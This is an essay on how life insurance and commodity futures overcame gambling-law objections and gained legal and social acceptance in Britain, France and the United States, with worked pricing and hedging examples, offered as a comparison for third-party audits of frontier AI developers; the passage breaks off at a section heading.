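# How long new information institutions took to win legal and social acceptance, and what this suggests for AI auditing

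## What an information institution is and how its acceptance is dated

An information institution is a lasting arrangement, such as a market, an agency, a survey or an audit, whose output other people rely on as a judgement of facts or risks. Examples include life insurers, futures exchanges, credit bureaus, polling firms and company auditors. Several of them worked for years under legal or moral suspicion while producing information that people found useful. How long that suspicion lasted, and why, is relevant to third-party audits of frontier developers, a much newer practice that could become an information institution. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a third-party audit, an outsider with access to non-public information examines a company and reports whether its claims are true or whether it meets a standard.

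Information institutions produce several kinds of output. A market produces a price. People who trade contracts for future deliveries of orange juice have good reason to study the weather in Florida, where frost ruins oranges. Richard Roll found in 1984 that their prices improve on government weather forecasts, a result the economist Robin Hanson cites in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). A credit score is a number, computed from a borrower's past debts and payments, that lenders use to judge how likely repayment is. In an opinion poll, a firm asks perhaps a thousand people the same questions and estimates from their answers what millions think. In a company audit, an outside accountant examines books that shareholders never see and gives an opinion on whether the published accounts are fair.

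Information institutions often informed the public only as a by-product of serving another purpose. Futures exchanges let farmers and millers hedge, or pass the risk of a price change to someone willing to carry it. In Hanson's account, the accurate price is a side effect of speculators seeking profit. A life insurer sells protection to families and, in doing so, estimates the chance of dying at forty.

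Hanson uses the phrase "info institutions" more loosely. In *On Prediction Market Regulation*, a comment to the US futures regulator, he groups markets with gossip, academia and journalism and argues for treating them all alike unless there is a specific reason not to. But gossip does not fit a history of acceptance, because it has no operator and no output that a court could admit or a ministry could require, and so no event by which to date its acceptance.

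### Were financial products once illegal as gambling?

Hanson writes in *How Limit “Gambling”?* that "most familiar financial products were once illegal as gambling," and lists stocks, options, futures and insurance. *The Information Edge*, an episode of Angelo Calvello's podcast, extends the claim to pretty much all financial markets. The New Zealand economist Eric Crampton (2026) makes the same claim about insurance in *Gambling on futures*. He writes that it was illegal in Western countries until a few centuries ago, when commerce needed it and lawyers found a way to make it sound less like a bet. If this is right, a gambling ban is close to a normal stage in a new institution's development, and is weak evidence about whether the institution is any good.

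Testing the claim requires a dated record, for each product in each country, of the statute or judgment against it, the ground, the penalty, and whether people had traded it lawfully before. The ground matters because many old bans had nothing to do with gambling. A thirteenth-century decree of Pope Gregory IX, which writers often cite as a ban on marine insurance, was about usury. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720 stopped people from forming companies without a charter. Neither is evidence that anyone mistook insurance or shares for a bet. Much of the raw material for American futures, options and short sales is in *Legislation Against Speculation and Gambling in the Forms of Trade*, where the New York lawyer T. Henry Dewey (1905) collected the statutes.

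The evidence that fits Hanson's account least well comes from an OUPblog post by the legal historian Stuart Banner. He reports that American courts in the late 1700s enforced wagers on horse races and presidential elections but refused to enforce stock sales that judges thought too risky. By the mid-1800s the courts had reversed both positions. This only partly supports Hanson. Courts did refuse to enforce some stock sales, but at the time the winner of an ordinary bet on a horse could sue for the money, so a general rule against gambling can hardly have been the reason.

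Other evidence complicates the picture further. Prospect's *Gambling is a feature of capitalism not a bug* describes insurance, share dealing and betting growing up together in London's coffee houses. Gentlemen at Edward Lloyd's bet on the fate of ships, and merchants realised they could pass on the risk of a voyage there. Brenner and Brenner (1990), in *Gambling and Speculation*, argue that lawyers at times wrongly read anti-gambling laws as prohibiting futures and insurance contracts. If so, some of the "bans" were legal errors that no legislature had voted for.

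The safest claim is that most familiar financial products conflicted with gambling law in some form, at some time and place. Banner's dates do not fit the stronger claim that all of them were forbidden at first and exempted later.

### What "illegal" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "illegal" covers two different situations. A void contract is one that no court will enforce, so the loser of a bet can refuse to pay, but nobody is punished for making it. A criminal prohibition exposes people to punishment. Britain's *Gaming Act 1845* contained both. Section 18 declared wagering contracts "null and void" and barred the winner from suing, even for stake money held by a third person. Section 17 made cheating at play a crime.

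Section 18 remained in force for 162 years, until the relevant part of the *Gambling Act 2005* took effect on 1 September 2007. London's financial markets grew enormously in the meantime, although the rule might in principle have voided some of their contracts. *Commodity Futures Contracts and the Gaming Act*, by Chaikin and Moher, describes the line between a legitimate investment and an unenforceable wager as a problem that lawyers had never satisfactorily resolved. Parliament exempted investment business from section 18 in 1986. An institution can survive for a long time with void contracts if its members can enforce payment in some other way, such as expulsion from the exchange, but police action is much harder to survive.

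In the United States, the end of a criminal ban is often harder to date than its start. I. Nelson Rose (2025), in *How Securities Trading Became Legally Not Gambling*, points out that federal courts and virtually all state courts cannot create crimes, so a criminal ban has to start with a statute. It can end when a legislature authorises the activity or deletes the prohibition, or when a court finds that the activity lacks some element of the offence, as California's Supreme Court did when it decided that the card game bridge is mostly skill.

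### The wagering contract

In a wagering contract, two people who profess opposite views about a future uncertain event agree that one will pay the other depending on how it turns out. Neither has any other interest in the contract, and each must be able to win and able to lose. The classic English statement of this definition is Mr Justice Hawkins's, in the Queen's Bench judgment in *Carlill v. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* in July 1892, where he admitted that the boundary between wagers and other contracts was narrow. The company had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its product three times a day for two weeks. A customer named Carlill used it as directed, fell ill and sued, and the company argued, among other things, that its promise was a bet.

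Hawkins illustrated a wager with a bet on a horse called Tortoise. A stakes £100 on Tortoise to win the Derby at ten to one against. If Tortoise wins, B pays A £1,000; otherwise, A pays B £100. The bet is still a wager if one of them owns a share in the horse, because that interest is separate from the bet. Carlill's contract was not a wager because she could gain £100 by falling ill, but the company won nothing from her if she stayed well. That December, the Court of Appeal also dismissed the betting argument in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*.

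Both sides must also intend a wager, and a judge may look beyond the wording to decide whether they did. Hawkins recalled an older case in which the price of a horse depended on whether it could trot eighteen miles in an hour. The horse failed, and the buyer claimed it for a shilling. The court treated the "sale" as a bet of the horse against £200.

This definition left sellers of risk two defenses. They could show that a party had some other interest in the event, as life insurers did through the rule of insurable interest, which requires the buyer of a policy to stand to lose by the death. Or they could show that the contract was about something else, such as grain that one side meant to deliver. Banner similarly explains where American courts drew the line by saying that judges tolerated risk as a means to some useful end but disapproved of it as an end in itself.

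Neither argument accounts well for information. Most people who benefit from an accurate price are not parties to the contract, and Hawkins's test covers only the two people who signed it. Regulation later had the same gap. Hanson observed in 2003 that American agencies existed to approve markets for hedging, raising capital and even entertainment, but that none had the job of approving a market because its prices were informative. He wrote that such markets were "only allowed by accident".

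### When federal law displaces state law

American cases are more complicated because the federal government and a state can disagree about the same contract. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where the text of a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, which courts infer when there is no explicit text.

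Stock trading enjoys the express kind. The Securities Exchange Act contains a clause that prevents state wagering laws from invalidating options and other securities that it governs. Rose explains that Congress needed such clauses because many states still had gambling statutes that could reach these trades. (The clause gives no shelter to bucket shops, where a broker bets against the customer without placing any trade on an exchange.)

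The legal status of event contracts, which pay out according to whether a stated event happens, is unsettled in the United States. In September 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Kalshi, which runs a federally regulated exchange for these contracts. It held in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) that federal commodities law neither expressly nor impliedly displaces the gambling laws of Ohio and Tennessee. According to the law professor Steve Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026), by 9 November three appeals courts had split two to one on the central questions, and Utah had charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies. Because a contract can trade under federal supervision while a state prosecutes the people who offer it, any American date for legal acceptance has to specify the level of government.

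### Five dates and a subtraction

With those distinctions in hand, five dates describe how far an institution has come.

| Date | What fixes it | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | The institution starts producing its output for people who rely on it | A first policy, trade, score, survey or audit report |
| Demonstrated usefulness | Evidence available at the time shows that it does its job better than the alternatives | A track record or a side-by-side comparison |
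| Legal recognition | A court or statute first treats the core activity as lawful or the output as valid | A judgment, a statute or a repeal |
| Official reliance | The state itself uses the output, requires it or gives it legal force | A regulation or a government purchase |
| Social acceptance | Ordinary use is widespread and no longer needs moral defence | Uptake figures or opinion surveys |

The order can vary. A government may require an institution's output before anyone has shown it to be accurate, and one statute can supply legal recognition and official reliance on the same day. Some institutions never needed legalising. Where anyone may conduct an election poll, for example, legal recognition has to mean something other than permission, such as a court admitting a survey as evidence.

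The acceptance lag is the year of legal recognition minus the year of demonstrated usefulness. Official reliance is sometimes a more informative end point, and this is marked in the text where it applies. A reversal is a ban, repeal or loss of standing after an institution has won acceptance.

In an invented example, merchants in a farming region open a rainfall exchange in 1850, where people trade contracts that pay out if the summer is dry. By 1862 the prices have predicted rainfall better than the almanacs over twelve summers, and the newspapers print the comparison. A court first enforces a rainfall contract in 1881. In 1895 the government begins using the exchange's prices to decide how much relief grain to store. Then inspectors catch a ring of traders bribing the men who read the rain gauges, and in 1899 the legislature bans the exchange. It lifts the ban in 1921. By 1935 most farmers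 use the contracts and hardly anyone objects.

The lag to legal recognition is 19 years (1862 to 1881), and the lag to official reliance is 33 years (1862 to 1895). The years from 1850 to 1862 don't count, since nobody yet had good grounds for trusting the prices. The reversal lasted 22 years (1899 to 1921) and is counted separately. Counting straight through to 1921 would give a lag of 59 years, even though the exchange operated lawfully for 18 of them.

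The lag can also be negative. If the court had enforced a contract in 1855, the lag would be −7 years, meaning that the law accepted the exchange before anyone had shown that it worked. This could realistically happen with audits, because a plausible argument can be enough for a legislature to require them.

### How far the lags can be trusted

The lag is easy to calculate, but the dates behind it are hard to establish, especially the date of demonstrated usefulness. Suppose an economist in 1960 reworked the rainfall exchange's records and showed that its prices were already more accurate than the almanacs by 1855. The lag would grow from 19 years to 26, although nobody in 1855 knew the prices were better. It is fairer to date usefulness by what contemporaries could see, since judges and legislators had nothing else to respond to. But good comparisons from the time are often missing, and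 later research then has to fill in. That research can come years later, as with Roll's paper on orange juice, which appeared when the futures had been trading for well over a decade.

Institutions that failed are harder to find than those that lasted, and this biases the lags in a way that more careful dating can't repair. If twenty new institutions appear, and ten win recognition after about 25 years while the other ten vanish, the average lag among the survivors is 25 years. A newcomer's prospects are a good deal worse than that number suggests: an even chance of never getting there. New Zealand's iPredict is one that vanished. Its Securities Commission held that the prediction market's contracts were futures, and the financial regulator supervised it as a futures exchange, until in 2015, as Crampton tells it, the government "strangled it with red tape". (Crampton still misses it, and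 is not a neutral witness.)

The lag in one country may be a poor guide to the lag in another. In February 2026 New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs told two foreign prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, not to let New Zealanders trade, because it considered such markets illegal under the country's gambling laws. New Zealand had once classed this kind of product as a futures contract, and the American federal regulator was still overseeing Kalshi as an exchange.

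The cases are also not independent. Roy Kreitner's *Speculations of contract* describes courts at the turn of the twentieth century struggling with speculation in both commodity futures and the transfer of life insurance policies. If judges changed their minds about risk in general, the lags for futures and life insurance partly reflect the same change. Eight or so cases that are not fully independent are enough to give a rough range and some idea of the causes, but far too few for a statistical forecast.

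## Life insurance

A life insurer promises to pay a fixed sum when a particular person dies, in return for a premium, usually paid every year. The premium ought to depend on the chance of dying at the customer's age, but for a long time insurers made little effort to estimate that chance. According to John Francis's London chronicle *Annals, Anecdotes and Legends*, insurers customarily charged 5 percent of the sum insured until the 1760s, regardless of the customer's age.

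### From a mortality table to a premium

A mortality table starts with a group of people and gives the number still alive at each later age. The astronomer Edmond Halley published a famous early one in 1693 in *An Estimate of the Degrees of the Mortality of Mankind*, using five years of births and burials at Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. He preferred Breslau to London because few strangers moved there and its clerks recorded the age of everyone who died. Nobody had counted the living, so Halley inferred that there were 34,000. He attributed the irregularities in his figures to chance.

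Take 531 people aged 30. In Halley's table 523 of them reach 31, 515 reach 32 and 507 reach 33, so eight die each year. Suppose that all 531 buy a three-year policy that pays £100 at the end of the year in which the holder dies. The insurer will have to pay out £800 at the end of each year. It can earn interest in the meantime, and at Halley's rate of 6 percent, £1 due in one year is worth £0.9434 now, £1 due in two years £0.8900, and £1 due in three years £0.8396. The present value of all the claims is therefore

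£800 × (0.9434 + 0.8900 + 0.8396) = £2,138.

If everyone pays once, at the start, the price is £2,138 ÷ 531, or £4.03 each.

Yearly payments need one more step, because the dead stop paying. All 531 people pay the first premium, 523 the second and 515 the third. If each payment were £1, the insurer would receive a stream worth

£531 + (£523 × 0.9434) + (£515 × 0.8900) = £1,483

today. The yearly premium is 2,138 ÷ 1,483, or £1.44. A real insurer adds something for expenses and for the chance that the table is wrong.

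A person's risk of dying hardly changes over three years but changes a great deal over a lifetime. Halley put the odds against dying within a year at 100 to 1 for a man of 20 and 38 to 1 for a man of 50. On those odds, one year's cover of £100 should cost about £0.93 at 20 and £2.42 at 50. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, it attracts older customers and loses younger ones.

The Insurance Hall of Fame's *James Dodson* credits Dodson, an English mathematician, with the level premium, the usual way to price lifelong cover. The customer pays the same amount every year, more than the risk costs in youth and less than it costs in old age. The early excess goes into a reserve, which earns interest and pays for the later deaths. This makes lifelong cover affordable, but it leaves the insurer holding a large sum that it will not need for decades.

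Halley's table was immediately useful to anyone who sold annuities, which pay a yearly income until the buyer dies. The English government was selling them for seven times the yearly payment. Halley calculated that an annuity for a 20-year-old was worth nearly thirteen times the payment. The Crown ignored his advice for almost a hundred years, according to Cabinet magazine.

### Britain: betting on strangers, and the Equitable

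London underwriters had been insuring lives since the sixteenth century without any such table, and much of the business was betting. *La réglementation des assurances sur la vie en France (1681-1938)*, by the legal historian Marine Vigneron (2020), compares France with England. It describes policies that strangers took out on Sir Robert Walpole, the prime minister, at premiums that rose whenever he seemed to be in danger. In 1765 the people transporting some 800 German emigrants abandoned them in London without food or shelter. When the first of the emigrants died, Londoners began betting on how many would be dead within a week.

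English judges did not object to insuring a life as such. In 1690 the Court of Chancery found for underwriters who had insured a dying man after a neighbour assured them that he was healthy, but it did so because of the fraud. In *Earl of March v. Pigot* (1771), the court enforced a bet between two heirs on whose father would die first.

The first life insurance office to last, the Amicable, received a charter from Queen Anne in 1706. Every member paid £6 4s a year, whatever their age, and the office divided a set sum among the heirs of those who had died. Families could not know in advance what they would get, because each share shrank in years when more members died. *On the First Parliamentary Committee of Insurance* records that when several people sought a charter for a rival office in 1707 or 1708, the Amicable's lawyers blocked it.

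Half a century later the Amicable turned Dodson away because, at 45, he was too old, and he began designing a rival. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries holds the manuscript tables that he calculated in 1756 from London's records of deaths. He made a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that the risk of death was "as great as any author has conceived it to be". His data also included 1740, a year that Francis compares to a plague.

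The promoters petitioned for a charter in 1757, and the government's law officers reported against it in 1761. Accounts of their reasons differ. The best-known objection in the *Report in 1761 of the Attorney and Solicitor-General on the Petition* is that the scheme depended on calculations nobody had tried in practice. Francis quotes the attorney general as thinking the terms were not "sufficiently high", and Vigneron writes that the officials thought the starting capital was too small. The prices were in fact much too high, but these objections are compatible, because a small capital is more alarming if nobody knows whether the prices are adequate.

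The Equitable could still legally open as a private society after the refusal. Dodson had died, but the antiquarian Edward Rowe Mores and others signed a deed of settlement and opened it in 1762, five years after the petition.

The society sold only four policies at its first meeting and about thirty over the next four months. The directors numbered the 25th policy 275 to make the society look bigger, and they swore never to reveal who had applied. The number of policies fell from 564 in 1768 to 490 in 1770. Francis partly blames the high prices. In 1771 a man of 20 paid £3 9s 4d a year for £100 of cover, women paid more, and sellers of beer paid a surcharge of 11 percent.

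In 1776 the society got good evidence that its method worked. Its actuary, William Morgan, compared its assets and expected income with what it was likely to owe, as the mathematician Richard Price had urged. Vigneron reports a surplus of about £25,000. The society cut its premiums by a tenth, and by 1796 it had more than 5,000 policies. By 1800 it had added £258 in bonuses to every £100 of cover bought in 1762.

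The surplus is better evidence that the society was safe than that its table was accurate, because Dodson had overestimated deaths, and an insurer that charges for more deaths than occur will accumulate money. A proper check of the table came only in the 1830s, when the Equitable published *Tables showing the total number of persons assured in the Equitable Society*, a record of how long its members had lived since 1762.

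The British state began relying on a mortality table in 1808, when it sold life annuities priced from Price's table of deaths in Northampton. That table also overestimated deaths. The error benefited insurers, who collected premiums for longer than they had planned, but the government lost money because its annuitants lived to collect more payments than they had paid for. The government took about twenty years to correct the prices.

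### Insurable interest and the Act of 1774

The Equitable's rules of 1762 already guarded against betting by requiring anyone who insured another person's life to have an interest in it at least equal to the sum insured. In 1773 Richard Oliver, a London MP, proposed banning life insurance altogether. The Commons refused because it thought life insurance useful, and instead chose a rule much like the Equitable's.

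In the preamble to the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, Parliament complained of "a mischievous kind of gaming". The first of the Act's four short sections voids an insurance if the person who benefits has no interest in the life insured, or in any other event the policy covers. The second requires the policy to name that person. The third limits recovery to the value of their interest. The fourth exempts ships and goods, which a separate law already covered. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1797, that earlier law required the insured to have property at stake, partly to stop people from using marine policies as wagers.

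The cap in the third section matters as much as the requirement of an interest. A lender who is owed £200 can insure the borrower's life for £200, and the policy covers the debt if the borrower dies. If he could insure it for £5,000, the other £4,800 would be a bet on the borrower's death. A stranger has no loss to cover, so his whole policy would be a bet.

The Act also applied to policies on events other than deaths. Brokers had sold policies for 35 guineas that would pay 100 if the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat living in London, proved to be a woman. In 1777, Lord Mansfield held that such policies were void because the buyers had no insurable interest.

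Judges later had to decide what counted as an interest. English courts required a financial one, so in *Halford v. Kymer* (1830) a father could not insure his child's life for his own benefit. But in *Ashley v. Ashley* the court let a policyholder sell a policy to someone with no interest in the life, because the Act did not mention transfers. A stranger could therefore still profit from a death by buying the policy second-hand. Many American investors have done this since the 1990s, and *The transformation of morals in markets* describes the moral unease it still causes.

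The Act did not confine life insurance to families either. From 1824 to 1834, 24 percent of the policies sold by one Manchester insurer were for the benefit of someone other than the person insured, and the share rose to 37 percent in the next decade. Many of these policies secured loans.

### France: from prohibition to permission

The French maritime ordinance of 1681 banned all life insurance. The Netherlands (1570), Amsterdam (1598) and Sweden (1667) already had similar bans, and Genoa required the Senate's permission from 1588. Eric Crampton's claim that insurance was once illegal in Western countries is therefore true of life insurance in much of continental Europe, but not in England.

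French jurists gave several reasons for the ban. One was that these contracts were wagers. Another, drawn from Roman law, was that a free person's life has no price and so cannot be insured. The eighteenth-century jurist Robert Joseph Pothier gave the example of a father who sends his son to Martinique and insures him for a hundred pistoles against death on the voyage. Pothier considered the contract void because putting a price on the boy was indecent, even though the father was hardly gambling. Others feared that a policy would tempt the beneficiary to commit murder.

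Vigneron defends the drafters of 1681 by arguing that they had only wagers to judge, since nobody yet had the tables to price anything better. That is reasonable for 1681, but it does not explain why jurists repeated the same arguments in 1804, forty years after the Equitable opened. It is also hard to see why a payment on death was immoral when France allowed life annuities, whose sellers gain when the customer dies early.

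In 1788 the French king authorised a Royal Company to insure lives, but only with the consent of the person insured. The Revolution destroyed it within a few years. In 1804 Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, told the legislature that France had always prohibited life insurance, which he called odious, even though the king had authorised the Royal Company only 16 years earlier.

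The Commercial Code of 1807 dropped the old ban on life insurance but did not expressly permit it. It allowed people to insure things "estimable in money" against the risks of navigation, and a councillor of state, Louis Corvetto, explained that this covered a man's liberty but not his life. Ten years later, as finance minister, Corvetto opposed a new life insurance company, and its promoters founded a savings bank instead.

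On 28 May 1818 the Conseil d'État, which advised the government on law, issued an opinion approving companies that would pay a fixed sum at death in return for yearly payments. It reasoned that the Civil Code already allowed other contracts that depended on chance, and that people bought life insurance out of a generous wish to protect those they loved. A policy on someone else's life was valid if that person consented, whereas English law required that the buyer stand to lose money by the death. In December 1819 the government authorised the first company, whose statutes followed the Equitable's.

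Even then, the legality of life insurance was not entirely secure. Pierre-Sébastien Boulay-Paty, a judge at Rennes, argued that the ordinance of 1681 still applied because an opinion of the Conseil was not a law. The first French statute to mention life insurance companies, in 1850, did so only because it taxed them.

Few people bought life insurance after it was permitted. The first company sold 4,696 policies in the 1820s and 4,324 in the 1830s, and its lifelong cover fell from 317,000 francs in 1825 to 231,000 in 1840. Savers preferred the tontine, a pool in which surviving members divide the shares of those who die. Rietsch's *Tontines et assurances sur la vie* describes the tontine as the dominant model in the first half of the century and a mere curiosity a hundred years later.

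### The United States: legal but unpopular

American law resisted life insurance much less. Pennsylvania's House declared in 1811 that it would be "highly beneficial", and the state chartered a company the following year. In *Lord v. Dall* (1815), the highest court in Massachusetts enforced a policy that a woman held on the life of the brother who supported her, because her dependence on him gave her a sufficient interest in his life. A New York law of 1840 went further by letting a wife insure her husband's life and keep the payout from his creditors, as long as the yearly premium did not exceed $300.

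Yet hardly anyone bought policies before the 1840s. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* cites the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's figures, which show that 15 companies had less than $5 million of insurance in force in 1840, and 43 companies had almost $205 million in 1860. The amount in force grew by an average of more than 20 percent a year.

The best-known explanation comes from Zelizer (2017). *Morals and Markets*, first published in 1979, argues that Americans resisted life insurance because it put a price on something sacred. Religious critics questioned whether a man had the right to make his life the subject of a bargain. Some people thought insuring a life would hasten its end, and her chapter *Human Values and the Market* attributes much of the resistance to such superstitions. Wives were often opponents, and many saw the payout as blood money.

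In Zelizer's account, insurers overcame this by changing how they sold policies. From the 1830s they talked less about finance and more about piety and fatherly duty. They described a man who bought a policy as unselfish, because he would never collect the money himself, and accused those who refused of leaving their children to starve. Many companies became mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, and so looked more like charities than businesses. Insurers also sent agents to people's homes, which Zelizer sees as a response to strong resistance among customers.

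Sharon Murphy's *Protecting Middle-Class Families* starts with why families needed life insurance. A farmer's widow still had the land and could often turn to relatives and neighbours or marry again, but a city clerk's widow lost the family's whole income. Murphy argues that the panic of 1837 and the depression of 1839 to 1843 made this danger plain to a growing middle class that lived on salaries. She studies who bought policies between 1830 and 1850 to see whether they belonged to this class. Middle-income families later became the core of the market.

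It is hard to choose between the two explanations on timing alone, because the new sales talk, the financial panic, the New York law and the growth of cities all came within about fifteen years. Mutual companies and agents also fit either explanation. Mutuals may have looked virtuous, but they also needed little capital from investors, and agents help sell any complicated product that people tend to put off buying.

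The opposition of wives is the best evidence for Zelizer, since they stood to gain most from a policy and on a purely economic account should have wanted one. However, the complaint about them comes from a writer who favoured insurance and had a motive to blame the customers. Murphy's account better explains why sales rose when they did. Ministers had endorsed life insurance and courts had enforced it, but this did little for sales while most families could still live off the land. The economic changes probably created the demand, while the moral objections shaped how insurers met it. The French opinion of 1818 supports Zelizer on the role of moral objections, because the Conseil had already described the policy as an act of family affection.

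### Two repairs to trust

Once millions of dollars depended on promises that would fall due decades later, customers had to worry about whether insurers were spending their reserves. An insurer that does this can look prosperous from the outside for twenty years, because premiums are coming in and most of its customers are still young. Elizur Wright, a mathematician and anti-slavery campaigner, persuaded Massachusetts to pass a law in 1858 requiring insurers to hold reserves calculated from a mortality table, and he enforced it as one of the state's insurance commissioners. In 1861 the state also stopped companies from keeping the whole value of a policy when a customer missed a premium.

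These laws gave the industry's own calculations legal force. Anyone with the policy records and the table could check whether a company was solvent, but the calculations could not show whether its managers were honest.

That became clear in 1905, when a fight for control of the Equitable Life Assurance Society of New York, a separate company from the London one, reached the newspapers. The state legislature set up a committee under Senator William Armstrong, and the lawyer Charles Evans Hughes led the questioning. Hughes exposed large salaries, jobs for relatives, secret payments to politicians and the use of policyholders' money to help friendly banks. Two of the three biggest companies involved were mutuals, so ownership by policyholders had not given them much control.

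New York responded in 1906 with laws that limited sales expenses, banned political contributions by insurers and required yearly dividends. Before then, companies often held back dividends for up to twenty years and paid them only to customers who survived and kept up their premiums. The investigation had found little wrong with the mortality tables, and nobody proposed to ban life insurance itself, which was by then too ordinary to abolish. Reason points to Willa Cather's novel *The Song of the Lark*, set in the 1890s, in which a railwayman's $600 policy pays for a young woman to study music.

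### The five dates

| | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 1706, the Amicable (1762 for prices based on age) | 1788, and again from 1819 | 1812 for a commercial company; a fund for Presbyterian ministers dates from 1759 |
| Demonstrated usefulness | 1776, the Equitable's surplus | 1776, on British evidence | 1776, on British evidence |
| Legal recognition | 1774, by statute | 1788, lost in the Revolution; 1818 | 1812, by charter |
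| Official reliance | 1808, government annuities | 1850, a state pension fund priced from a mortality table | 1858, reserve law in Massachusetts |
| Social acceptance | About 1850 | About 1900 | About 1890 |

The dates for social acceptance could easily be wrong by twenty years, because nobody surveyed opinion and the uptake figures are incomplete.

Britain's lag to legal recognition is −2 years, or −70 if the Amicable's charter counts as recognition. The lag to official reliance was 32 years. When the law officers refused the Equitable in 1761, it had no results to show them, although the refusal is often described as a failure to see a good idea.

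The French lag is 12 years (1776 to 1788), followed by a reversal of about 25 years. The full 137 years from the ordinance of 1681 to the opinion of 1818 should not count as lag, because for most of that time nobody anywhere had shown that life insurance worked. France was delayed for a generation after 1790, when political upheaval and old legal arguments kept companies from using the evidence available in Britain.

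The American lag of 36 years is weak evidence about American law, because the question hardly arose there before 1812. The figure also depends on treating British results as evidence for Americans. If usefulness dates instead from 1868, when an American actuary published a table based on American policyholders, the lag becomes −56 years. The longer wait in the United States was for customers, with about thirty years between the first commercial charter and the first substantial sales.

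## Commodity futures

A commodity futures contract fixes a price today for a standard amount of a commodity, such as wheat, that the seller must deliver in a stated later month. Like an early life insurance policy, it could easily be a bet between two people with no other stake in the outcome. Parliament had dealt with this problem in life insurance by requiring buyers to have something to lose if the insured person died. A futures exchange could not have accepted a similar rule, because it needs speculators who own no wheat and don't want any.

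Modern exchanges are modelled on Chicago's, but Japan had a similar market much earlier. In 1730 its government authorised a market at Dojima in Osaka, where merchants traded rice for later delivery. In *Populists v. Theorists*, the economist David Jacks doubts that Japan's early rice trade is comparable to a modern futures market, because it operated in precarious and sometimes bizarre conditions.

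### A wheat trade, and how it ends without wheat

Suppose that in December a Chicago merchant, A, owns 10,000 bushels of wheat worth $1.90 a bushel. He plans to sell it to a miller in April and worries that the price will fall. He therefore sells 10,000 bushels of May wheat on the exchange, at $2.00, to a speculator, B, who expects the price to rise.

By April both prices have fallen by 30 cents. A sells his actual wheat to the miller for $16,000, $3,000 less than it was worth in December. But he has already sold 10,000 bushels of May wheat at $2.00 and can now buy the same amount at $1.70, which earns him $3,000. This gain cancels his loss on the grain, which is the purpose of hedging. If prices had risen by 30 cents, he would have made $3,000 on the grain and lost it on the futures.

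A now has two contracts, one to deliver wheat to B and one to receive wheat from D, the trader who sold to him in April. Suppose B has meanwhile sold to C at $1.90, and C has sold to D at $1.80. If all four insisted on delivery, D would hand A a warehouse receipt for 10,000 bushels, A would pass it to B, B to C, and C back to D. They can get the same result by paying only the differences in price, which is called set-off.

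| Trader | Sold at | Bought at | Result on 10,000 bushels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | $1.70 | +$3,000 |
| B | $1.90 | $2.00 | −$1,000 |
| C | $1.80 | $1.90 | −$1,000 |
| D | $1.70 | $1.80 | −$1,000 |

In Chicago, clerks compared their firms' books to find rings like this one. But a trader could still lose money if someone else in the ring defaulted. Chicago did not get a modern clearing house, which becomes the other party to every trade, until 1926.

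For B, C and D, the dealings look very much like a wager. None of them had any wheat, each traded on a prediction of a future price, and money changed hands depending on the outcome. That is close to Mr Justice Hawkins's definition of a wagering contract. The main difference is that each of them had to deliver or accept real wheat if he did not close his position in time.

Critics called such trades "wind dealing", and Jacks cites an estimate that only 3 percent of futures trades ended in delivery. In 1872 the amount of "wind wheat" that Americans traded overtook the whole annual crop. Speculators did not need much money. Brokers rarely asked for a deposit of more than 10 percent of the grain's value, and around 1900 many asked for none (Saleuddin, *The United States Federal Government and the Making of Modern Futures Markets*, 2017). A witness complained to Congress in 1892 that any young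 man in Chicago with $250 could offer as much wheat as farmers had laboured a year to grow.

### Chicago and its enemies

Merchants founded the Chicago Board of Trade in April 1848 as a market for grain for immediate delivery, and members almost immediately began making contracts for grain still on its way. In February 1859, Illinois gave the Board a charter that let it discipline its members and appoint grain inspectors. The Board adopted formal rules on deposits and delivery in 1865 and began publishing futures prices regularly in 1877. Later writers have given both 1859 and 1877 as the start of true futures trading, according to a chronology by the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

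By 1880 the telegraph was carrying the exchange's published prices to other cities, where merchants used them to price their own grain. By the 1920s Midwestern dealers usually based their prices for actual grain on Chicago futures, and markets in Liverpool and London also followed Chicago prices.

Market manipulation gave opponents of the exchange a better reason to object than their dislike of gambling. One form of manipulation was the corner, in which a speculator bought both the available grain and a large number of futures, so that people who had promised to deliver grain could get it only from him, at whatever price he set. The Board banned corners in 1868, but Saleuddin reports that it rarely enforced its rules on manipulation, and cites a count of 121 manipulations on the grain and meat exchanges of Chicago and other Midwestern cities.

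Critics of futures disagreed about their effect on prices. In the 1890s a national farmers' association condemned wheat futures for lowering the price of wheat, and three weeks later 500 millers condemned them for raising it.

Members of Congress introduced about 200 bills to regulate, tax or ban futures between the 1880s and 1920. The most dangerous to futures trading were the anti-option bills of 1892, sponsored by Representative William Hatch and Senator William Washburn. Jacks describes the Hatch bill as a 10 percent tax on grain and cotton futures, enough to wipe out a speculator's margin. The economist Holbrook Working recounts in *Futures Markets Under Renewed Attack* (1963) that the bill narrowly failed in 1893. Congress was about to expire, so the House had to suspend its rules to take a final vote, which required a two-thirds majority. Members voted 172 to 124 in favour, 26 votes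 short. The House passed a similar bill in the next Congress, but the Senate did not.

In Working's account, economists who defended futures argued that speculation steadied prices, but their argument assumed that speculators were skilled. Defenders therefore came to rely on hedging, which was obviously useful to grain merchants. Like the life insurers, the exchanges survived by pointing to the protection they offered, and the value of futures prices to everyone else played little part.

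The Board also fought bucket shops, which took business from its members and made the whole trade look disreputable. A bucket shop customer might "buy" 1,000 bushels at the latest Chicago price and put down a few cents a bushel. The shop kept his money if the price fell by that much and paid him if it rose. Bucket shops could not operate without the Board's prices, so the Board made telegraph companies promise not to supply them and vetted everyone who applied for the quotations.

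### Holmes and the greatest of bucket shops

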